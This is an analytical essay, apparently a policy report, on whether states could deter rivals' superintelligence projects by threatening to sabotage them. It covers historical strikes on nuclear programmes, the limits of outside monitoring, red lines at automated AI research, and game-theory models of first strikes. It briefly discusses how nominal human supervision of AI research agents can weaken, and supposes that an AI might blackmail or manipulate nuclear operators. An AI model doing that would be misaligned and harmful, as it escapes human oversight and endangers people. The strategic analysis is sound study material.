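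The two researchers' 2011 study examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks slowed the target's progress towards a bomb, though only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful, because bombers often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime result rests on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime raids, Osirak and al-Kibar, both against countries that had concentrated their work in one place.

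Attacks caused the most delay when they came long before the victim could have built a bomb. That is also when an attacker has the weakest legal justification. A state following MAIM would have the same problem if it attacked a project before automated AI research began.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that an attack on Iran would work, because its facilities were dispersed, some were probably secret, and its own experts could rebuild them. They also thought an attack was less likely than it seemed from the news, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear programme the following year. This fits the 2010 finding about past conflict, though it is only one case.

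### How AI projects differ

Osirak and al-Kibar were each a single reactor, and losing it stopped the project. Iran had three known enrichment plants, including Fordow, which was built under a mountain. The few campuses big enough to train a frontier model are easier to see and damage than Fordow, so for now AI looks like a better target in this respect than Iran's programme.

A raid on those campuses might still wreck the plants but leave their product intact, as the raid on Iran did. An AI developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, whereas Iran cannot copy its uranium and would need years to replace a lost stock. Iran still needs centrifuges to enrich the uranium further, and the developer would similarly need other chips to use the model.

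Attackers would probably find AI expertise harder to destroy than nuclear expertise. Albright said of Iran that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and Israel could hope to destroy it by killing a fairly small number of specialists. But many more people work on AI, they move between companies and publish some of their methods, and much of what they know is in software that their colleagues can keep using.

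Private companies own most of the AI projects a state might attack, and they could react differently from a government. Investors might refuse to pay for another data centre in a place an enemy had just bombed, much as France refused to rebuild Osirak. The Gulf projects suggest that demand for computing power can outweigh the fear of attack. A government might also take over the project, move it to a secret site and direct it towards military uses. Braut-Hegghammer describes a similar response in Iraq, where bombing a civilian reactor led to a hidden weapons programme.

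The victim of an attack on an AI project would have less room than Iraq to expand its programme. Saddam could promise ten times the money because Iraq's programme was small, but the leading AI developers already spend about as much as they can raise. A government could pool the chips of several companies, which might double or triple the computing power behind one project. The nearer the project was to completion, the more it would have to speed up to make up for the attack. If six months of work remained and the attack destroyed another six months' worth, the project would have to go twice as fast to finish on time.

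AI developers can recover faster than nuclear programmes have. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the strike on Osirak, and Iran had not begun to repair its damaged plants after 16 months. Yandex restored its key services within weeks, although a new gigawatt campus would take far longer. Short delays may also matter more in AI. Six months matters little in a nuclear programme that has lasted decades, and a bomb that arrives six months late will still deter an invasion. MAIM's defenders can therefore accept that attacks on nuclear programmes brought only modest delays and still think similar delays could decide a race to superintelligence.

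### Plans against nuclear-armed rivals

The countries that lost nuclear facilities to peacetime raids were militarily weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States all have them. The closest precedents for an attack by one of these countries on another's AI project are plans that nobody carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several.

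Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after it had acquired the bomb. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States did not attack, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border conflict in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but did not.

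These decisions seem to conflict with the 2010 finding that the prospect of retaliation made no difference, but that study covered only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and it counted plans together with attacks. Fear of retaliation may do much to stop a government from ordering an attack even if it has little effect on planning. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid might well have led to war.

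Fuhrmann also found that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, even though several democracies considered building the bomb or built it. A Chinese strike on American data centres would therefore be unusual both because the United States is a democracy and because it has a large nuclear arsenal. An American strike on Chinese data centres would fit the pattern better, but would carry much the same risk of nuclear war.

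Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991 and missed, and Ukraine has hit data centres in Russia. But both attackers were already at war, whereas the United States and China are at peace. Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over advanced AI unlikely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Covert sabotage on the scale of Stuxnet is easier to imagine between nuclear powers, but Stuxnet affected Iran so little that analysts still disagree about whether it caused any real delay.

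## Knowing when a rival has come too close

A state that means to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds has to know how close the project is to succeeding. Israel could time its raid on Syria's al-Kibar reactor by when the reactor would start up, but AI projects have no comparable date. Their buildings are easy to find, but the progress that might justify an attack happens in software. In 2026, even investigators invited inside by a company found that progress hard to measure.

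### What outsiders can see

Satellite images show a large data centre from the time builders clear the ground. They reveal the size of the halls, the substations and the cooling equipment. Infrared images can show whether the site is giving off heat and so is probably running. In countries that publish planning documents and electricity contracts, these often state how much power the owner wants.

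A site's power supply roughly limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt site can run about 500,000 to 670,000 of them. Trade records and chipmakers' accounts help show how many chips a country has bought, although smuggling and renting chips abroad make the estimate less certain.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. Customer demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run may continue around the clock. But an owner can mix the two, as Yandex does when it switches servers to training in the evening. Fully automated AI research would be especially hard to pick out. It would consist largely of AI agents writing code and running experiments, and an agent uses chips in much the same way whether it works for the company's own researchers or a paying customer.

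Companies also reveal a good deal themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone can test released models, but companies may keep their best ones internal for months. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data. METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training since July.

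The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That argument no longer worked once Anthropic's internal models were included. A foreign government that relied on public releases would have noticed the acceleration late.

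### Why the visible signs can mislead

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM requires states to watch each other more closely than they can. States track chips and data centres partly because these are easy to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less than its American equivalents and surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

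DeepSeek is an imperfect example of hidden progress, because officials overlooked public information. The company had published a technical report on the underlying model, including the cost of training it, a month earlier. METR's findings support Arnold better. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An analyst counting Anthropic's chips would not have detected the change.

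MAIM works only if states can see that a rival's project is dangerous before it is finished. A sudden breakthrough could leave them so little time that the project succeeds before anyone abroad understands what has happened.

Intelligence agencies also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and more laboratories in allied countries. China probably has the easier job, because security at Western laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Americans can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but not the work they keep private. Under MAIM, the United States might therefore be more likely than China to misjudge its rival.

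Closer spying would help, but an intruder who can judge how advanced a project is can usually also steal from it. The victim cannot tell which the intruder intended, and has good reason to prevent both. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced than they are.

Even voluntary disclosure has this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said that explaining what drove the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A rival government would want the same details to judge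 whether it was in danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but deny that it is a fault of MAIM in particular. They argue that any race to superintelligence would leave states guessing about each other and tempt them to act too early, and that MAIM at least includes talks and eventual inspections to reduce the guesswork. Poor visibility would indeed be dangerous without MAIM, but malware already in place lets a government that misreads its rival attack within hours, when it might otherwise have just spent more on its own AI. MAIM would probably reduce the danger if the inspections came before the preparations for sabotage, but its proponents expect them to come afterwards.

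### False alarms and missed warnings

A state monitoring a rival's AI progress can raise a false alarm or overlook a real advance. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

American intelligence first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, then overestimated it. It missed important parts of the programme before the Gulf War. In 2002 it judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but after the 2003 invasion inspectors found that Iraq had not been doing so.

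False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when intelligence is fairly good, because harmless projects can be much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government examines 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50 are dangerous. Its analysts flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects (40) and 10 per cent of the harmless ones (95), so only 40 of their 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are right.

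The table shows what happens if the government changes its rule for raising the alarm, or if dangerous projects are more common. The second source is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's.

| Invented case | Alarms that are right | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One source, 5% of projects dangerous | 30% | 20% |
| Two sources, both must raise the alarm | 77% | 36% |
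| Two sources, either is enough | 21% | 4% |
| One source, 20% of projects dangerous | 67% | 20% |

Requiring two sources to agree avoids most false alarms but misses more than a third of the dangerous projects. The reduction in false alarms would be smaller in practice, because the same deception could fool both a satellite analyst and a hacker.

A government might attack even when it knows that most alarms are false. With one source, it faces 95 false alarms for every 40 correct ones. If attacks always worked, attacking on every alarm would make sense to a government that thought ignoring a dangerous project was more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. Leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence would easily put the ratio higher than that, and if they attacked on every alarm, most of their attacks would hit harmless projects.

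The rival, however, compares its chance of setting off an alarm if it keeps its project harmless, which is 10 per cent, with its chance if it makes the project dangerous, which is 80 per cent. Restraint still protects it. But if the analysts reassess the project every month and their errors are independent, a harmless project has a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year, which removes much of the reward for restraint.

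Errors would do less harm if states responded to an alarm with more spying or a private question before they turned to sabotage. MAIM's escalation ladder allows for this, although each extra check takes time.

### Drawing the line at fully automated research

A red line is a stated or understood threshold meant to trigger a response when crossed. For MAIM, the main one is fully automated AI research. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing such research, which he expects to take months and be visible to rivals, according to a post quoted by MIRI's Abecassis. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities.

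Abecassis doubts that a state could apply this red line in time. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step looks like crossing the line. A company can also move toward automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. A model's abilities can also grow after training, as engineers give it better tools and instructions, and its developers cannot predict by how much.

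A state could try to evade the red line by advancing in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Delaney gives the example of slowly adding computing power and enlarging training runs. There is also no clear point at which AI goes from helping with research to automating it.

Critics also fear that the last step will be too fast. Suppose a rival's spies take two months to notice that a project has reached full automation, its government takes one to decide and its saboteurs take another to act. The attack then comes four months after full automation, which is soon enough if the project needs six months to gain a decisive lead but too late if it needs only three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. Delaney agrees that this would probably give China time to respond to an American project, but adds that if progress were too slow, the United States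 might gain no decisive lead at all. MAIM's red line therefore works best at intermediate speeds.

The two objections are compatible, since progress could be gradual up to the line and very fast beyond it. AI could also speed up research dramatically before fully automating it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. A red line at full automation would leave much of that acceleration unopposed.

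Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see whether a state had crossed such a line. But it would also forbid much ordinary business, and companies have already built data centres larger than many such limits would allow. METR's finding about compute suggests that a developer could stay below a limit on chips and still improve its models faster every year. The signs that outsiders can observe most easily tend to be poor guides to danger, and better ones are found inside the company.

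### Ambiguity and mild sabotage as signals

MAIM's defenders argue that a red line can work without being exact. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. They also compare red lines to laws that require "reasonable" behaviour, which influence people without defining the word. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were certain that none would be.

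These examples show that vague threats can work, but they only partly fit automated research. An attack on a power grid or a flight into foreign airspace is a distinct event that both sides know is hostile, while the owner of an AI project may sincerely regard each step towards automation as normal business. Courts settle what vague laws mean, and people can look up earlier cases, but rival governments have few precedents and no court that both would obey.

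The grid's survival also does not show that the vague threat deterred rivals, since they may have had no reason to attack it in peacetime. A race to superintelligence would give them much stronger reasons to test a threat.

Ambiguity helps against evasion by small steps. If a state announces that it will attack when AI does half of a rival's research, the rival may feel safe at 49 per cent. If the state doesn't give a figure, the rival has to worry earlier. But the rival also has to worry about work the state would have tolerated, and it may respond by hiding that work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not influence anyone, and they want regular talks to make red lines clearer over time.

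If talks fail, states would fall back on early, limited sabotage as a warning. But even a rival that recognises the sabotage may not know which activity provoked it. If, in the same month, a company opened a data centre, started a training run and gave its AI agents more control over experiments, it could not tell from a damaged cooling system which of these to reverse. The saboteur could explain in a private message, but would then give up its anonymity.

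Mild sabotage may also encourage a rival to continue. A rival that recovers in a week could conclude that crossing the line has few consequences, and one that expects worse attacks to follow could hurry to finish its project. Such a warning works best when the rival already knows roughly what the saboteur objects to and the saboteur has stronger measures ready.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

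MAIM's red line was mostly hypothetical when it was proposed in March 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at the top level, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human help.

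In *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, Vlădescu (2026) reports that Claude agents also did the measuring. One searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. A rival without access to those messages and documents could not repeat the exercise. The finding that AI led a quarter of the activities is also weak evidence of how much of the progress it produced, because some activities matter more than others.

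On a strict reading, Anthropic had not crossed MAIM's red line, but only because the line requires full autonomy and a person still supervised the work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, far more than the thousands in Hendrycks's example. Supervision can also weaken without disappearing. Automated monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions that month, and a separate system passed about 50 of its most serious cases a week to people. Staff also supervised their own agents, so these figures do not show how much of the work people understood.

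A company could stay below the line indefinitely by keeping a person nominally in charge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes existing proposals for slowing AI because none depends on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. It also finds that Anthropic had not said what values of its new measures would trigger limits.

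The rise from about 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August averaged five percentage points a month. No government could easily defend bombing a data centre over a five-point rise, which is the difficulty Abecassis and Delaney predicted. The same figures suggest that the remaining distance might disappear soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection rests on a few months of data, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

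METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people. According to CNA, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

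METR had about as good a view as outsiders are likely to get, with internal test scores, about 15 interviews and frequent help from Anthropic's staff. Its opinion of what might slow further progress still changed several times as more data arrived. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. A foreign intelligence service might steal some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, but it could not ask the researchers to explain the numbers.

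OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* has since proposed a different measure, in which companies compare how well their models predict text the models have not seen before. The score, called log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. The table lists it with Anthropic's measures, which make up the first three rows.

| Measure | Value reported in 2026 | Drawback as a red line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research activities that AI leads | 26% in August | Ignores how important each activity is |
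| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | Relies on models that outsiders cannot test |
| Productivity reported by staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Comes from informal polls and interviews |
| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's models | Below 0.8, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4 | Leaves out later stages of training |

The measures are not interchangeable. Anthropic's staff feel 12 times as productive, but its models are improving only about twice as fast, perhaps because people overestimate the help they get or because other steps slow the work down. A state that drew its line at a tenfold increase would think Anthropic had crossed it if it used the first figure, but was still far from it if it used the second.

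Log-perplexity is conveniently a single number, but a red line based on it could have missed years of progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. Models also divide text into pieces differently, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

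*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of a company's research budget goes to capital rather than staff. Outsiders might estimate that share from published accounts, though a budget can shift towards computers for reasons unrelated to automation.

The American government has not publicly treated automated research as a red line for its own companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slower pace. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Trump was answering Amodei's essay, which appeared before the 26 per cent figure. A Chinese analyst could take the reply as evidence that Washington was not secretly seeking dominance, or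 that nobody in Washington would stop a company from seeking it. China's reaction would be hard to judge from public statements, because a government that had stepped up its spying or planted malware would keep quiet about it.

Companies also have a reason not to publish these measures. OpenAI said its figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged that shared safety standards mattered more. If a high score could provoke sabotage, companies and their governments would have a much stronger reason to stop publishing, or to choose definitions that kept the score low.

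## Incentives to strike first

A government must decide whether to attack a rival without knowing how close that rival is to superintelligence. It may attack preventively if it fears losing power relative to the rival, or pre-emptively if it fears the rival is about to strike. A government can fear decline even if its rival is peaceful, and mutual fear of attack can lead to pre-emption even when the balance of power is stable.

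### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things both sides want to keep, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a rising state promises to treat its rival well later but will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that this can cause war when power is about to shift so much that no bargain made today can make up for it.

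Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period costs each side 20 and gives the winner everything in both periods. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. By the second period the rising state has superintelligence, and the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 10 per cent. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the declining state, so the rising state could safely leave it with nothing. The rising state can hand over at most 100 in the first period, which is less than 120, so the declining state attacks.

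Both states would do better if the rising state gave up everything in the first period and 30 in the second. The declining state would then get 130 instead of 120, and the rising state 70 instead of 40. But both know that the rising state would not hand over the 30 in the second period.

A smaller shift in power would leave room for peace. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, a later war would be worth 30 to it. The rising state would have to leave it at least that much, so peace could be worth up to 130 to the declining state. A costlier war would also leave room for peace, because an immediate war is worth less than 100 to the declining state once its cost exceeds 40. A nuclear war would surely cost far more than that. Covert sabotage might cost much less, so a state that would never start a war over a rival's AI might still sabotage it.

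Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If so, a race also makes war between great powers more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much the same premises but hope that the threat of sabotage will stop the race before it leads to war.

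That hope has some support in theory. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled a state that can choose whether to build up its power. If its rival can see the build-up, the threat of preventive war deters it. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to finish in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not building up its power. MAIM's defenders count on the build-up being visible, but AI progress is hard to see from abroad.

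### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

Burdette and Demelash studied when such pressures might lead to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, they consider four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect,
- how well different preventive strategies would work,
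- how much those strategies would cost, and
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The danger of a first strike is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state to build it will keep its lead. The expected length of that lead matters because decline alone does not make an attack worthwhile. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it, partly because British leaders came to think they could live with a stronger America.

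Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack in order to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

MAIM's proponents mostly worry that a state that is behind will attack the leader. But the leader would probably find an attack easier. If AGI improves its weapons, hacking and intelligence, it can attack at less risk and with a better chance of success, and it knows that this advantage will disappear once its rival catches up. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent, perhaps without knowing whether AGI will be as powerful as it fears.

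Still, a monopoly does not force a state to defend it by war. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to stay that way. It had few bombs at first and was demobilising after a long war, and many Americans found preventive war repugnant. A state with an AI monopoly might have less destructive options, such as sabotage that killed nobody.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make preventive pressure especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the two-period example, if superintelligence turned out to make no difference to the military balance, the declining state could still hold out for 50 in the second period. Given that possibility, it would attack only if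 it thought the chance of the sharp decline was above 60 per cent.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays by political scientists and AI specialists that address uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks that fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided that governments can follow it through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

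Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. In their essays, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 fits Brundage's timetable better.

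Transparency would help with the misjudgements that worry Kreps, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In the two-period example, both states know everything about each other and still fight. Faster progress could make the commitment problem worse, because more power would shift before either side had time to negotiate. Kreps also admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stays secretive.

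### Fear of being struck

Whether a state strikes first depends on how much it expects to lose by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 30 if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and is struck, and nothing if it waits and nobody attacks. It then does better to strike first once it thinks the chance of being struck is above 0.30. If resilience cuts the loss from being struck to 40, the threshold rises to 0.75.

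A low threshold for striking first is dangerous because each side's fear adds to the other's, as Schelling described. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has already decided to attack, which is below its threshold. It also sees a 15 per cent chance that the rival, if it has not already decided to attack, will do so out of fear. The total chance of an attack is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 32 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the government strikes. If the threshold were 75 per cent, the same fears would leave the government far from striking.

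These thresholds assume that striking first removes the whole danger. That was nearly true of the missile silos in the Cold War example, but a state that loses its data centres can still strike the attacker's data centres in return. If a first strike removes only a share *e* of the danger, the threshold becomes 30 divided by the product of *e* and the loss from being struck.

| Share of the danger removed by striking first | Threshold if being struck costs 100 | Threshold if being struck costs 40 |
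|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.60 | striking never pays |
| One-fifth | striking never pays | striking never pays |

These figures still overstate the case for striking first, because an attack may provoke a rival that would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose striking first also carries a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from striking then rises from 30 to 80, and the threshold in the top row from 0.30 to 0.80.

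Vulnerable data centres are therefore a much weaker reason for pre-emption than vulnerable missiles. To protect its own AI project by striking first, a state would have to hit the bombers, missiles or hackers that threatened it. It could still have a preventive reason to destroy the rival's data centres, but doing so would not protect its own from an imminent attack.

The incentive to strike first would grow if armed forces came to depend on large data centres. Each side might run its cyberattacks with thousands of AI agents, or use a central AI system to direct its drones and air defences. Destroying the other side's data centres would then disarm part of its forces, so each side would have reason to strike first. Armed forces could reduce the danger by keeping smaller models on computers at their bases, though these models might be less capable.

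Additional rivals make an attack more likely but make pre-emption less worthwhile. If three rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. A fourth rival would raise it to 34 per cent, above the original threshold of 30 per cent. But disabling one of three rivals lowers the chance only from 27 to 19 per cent. If being struck means a loss of 100, disabling one rival reduces the expected loss by about 8 but causes a loss of 30. Disabling all three reduces the expected loss by 27 but causes a loss of 90.

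If there were several rival countries, their decisions to attack would not be fully independent, because one attack might encourage others to join in. Preventive attacks would also be less attractive, because a third country could overtake both the attacker and the victim while they repaired their data centres.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fear of nuclear retaliation does much to discourage a first strike, so it matters whether AI could prevent that retaliation. Fearon concluded in an essay for the same 2025 collection that it probably could not. To escape retaliation, a state would need AI that could either destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched.

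A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Fearon argues that even with brilliant analysis, the strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people performing as intended. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so an AI could not give a leader a reliable estimate of the strike's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and choose hiding places at random, by tossing coins if necessary.

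The more launchers a rival has, the harder it is to destroy all of them in a first strike, so small arsenals are more exposed. Suppose a rival has 200 separate launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher it rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. If the rival had only 20 launchers, the attacker would reach the same 82 per cent with a 99 per cent chance against each.

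A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons might remove the need to find every launcher. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before it was repaired. States could also disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes on paper. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which is a reason for caution about encryption. Truly random paper codes would be safe if used only once, because they do not rely on a mathematical problem that an AI might solve.

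A state can also get around missile defence by delivering nuclear bombs without ordinary missiles. It could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or release underwater drones near its ports. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Lake Baikal. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. In that case, a nuclear power responded to a threat to its deterrent by building a new weapon instead of attacking.

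Fearon published the essay before the 2026 AI breakthroughs in mathematics and cryptography, but already accepted that AI would make great advances on well-defined problems. The essay's argument rests more on missing information, unreliable machinery and the defender's freedom to respond, all of which would remain even if AI were much better than people at analysis.

The conclusion is weaker for a sudden breakthrough, because countermeasures take time. Some would also create new dangers. For example, missiles that need no further instructions after launch are safer from hackers but harder to call back. Fearon also concedes that there might be no good answer to an AI that could blackmail or manipulate the people who run a country's nuclear forces. One side might gain a brief advantage in conventional war if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable the other side's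 communications.

Fearon thinks a better chance of a successful strike would rarely tempt a leader to launch one in peacetime, but could make both sides more afraid in a crisis. In another of the essays, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. If a government wrongly believed that its rival's next model would reveal where its submarines were, it might try to destroy the data centre where the model was training. Because it would be trying to save its nuclear deterrent, it might accept far greater risks than it would for economic reasons.

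A threat of nuclear retaliation would be much easier to believe in response to an invasion than to the disabling of a data centre. Fearon notes that North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The outcome of a clash between nuclear powers depends heavily on which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war, and a government might care more about its own survival than its rival does about one AI project.

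### What the game models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to examine how these incentives combine. It models two identical countries that choose at the same time between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and the winner receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still wins with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

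Accelerating is always the better choice for each country if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma because both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if both had been careful. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries face a coordination game, in which each prefers to be careful as long as the other is. The table uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, which make the left-hand side 24.

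| What happens | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| This country is careful alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both countries accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With c at 40, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because 20 is better than −4. Even a country that recognises the danger therefore needs evidence that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. The model assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way. If one government thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the more worried one cannot count on restraint from its rival.

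Countries in the model cannot attack each other, but a penalty for accelerating would work like a threat of sabotage. With c at 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating while its rival holds back, so an expected penalty above 14 would make mutual restraint stable. An expected penalty above 24 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

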